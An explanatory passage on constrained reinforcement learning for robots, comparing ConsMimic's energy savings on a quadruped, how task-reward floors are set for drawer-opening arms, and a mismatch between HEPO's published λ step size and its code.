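On a real four-legged robot, ConsMimic reduced mechanical work per run by 14.5% compared with a task-only policy, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules. The standard deviations were around 500 joules, so the saving is uncertain. For this robot, Wen and colleagues also counted penalties on torque, power and abrupt actions as part of the task reward, so the performance floor covered these penalties as well as the robot's ability to follow speed commands.

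That choice matters for robot arms too. Under the cabinet's task reward, with 100-step episodes, an arm that opens the drawer in 50 steps earns 50, and a gentler arm that takes 80 steps earns 20. A floor based on the faster arm's reward would rule out the gentler one, even if both open the drawer every time, so a designer who doesn't mind the delay should set the floor on the success rate.

### Measuring the task and repeating the result

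All of these methods need a task reward that the program can measure during training. This is usually easy for an arm in simulation, where the program can read how far a drawer is open. It is harder for folding a shirt, and if the measure is wrong, as with the flipped brick, the performance requirement preserves the wrong behaviour. Methods that keep a policy close to a reference policy don't need the true reward in their training objective, so they are more useful when nobody can measure the task directly.

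HEPO seems to have had no independent replication or direct successor by late 2026. EIPO, *TGRL* and HEPO all come from the same laboratory. ConsMimic, from ETH Zurich, offers some outside support for the general idea.

The published code should make replication easier, but its step size for the multiplier λ differs from the paper's. Lee and colleagues list 0.01, while the command in Improbable AI's repository sets it to 0.0001. They describe updating λ once per round with Adam, an optimiser that usually changes a value by at most about the step size. Over the repository's suggested 1,500 rounds for the cabinet task, λ could reach about 15 with the larger step size but only about 0.15 with the smaller one. With the smaller step size, the main policy would train on nearly the plain sum of the two rewards, so any gain would have to come mostly from sharing data between the two policies.
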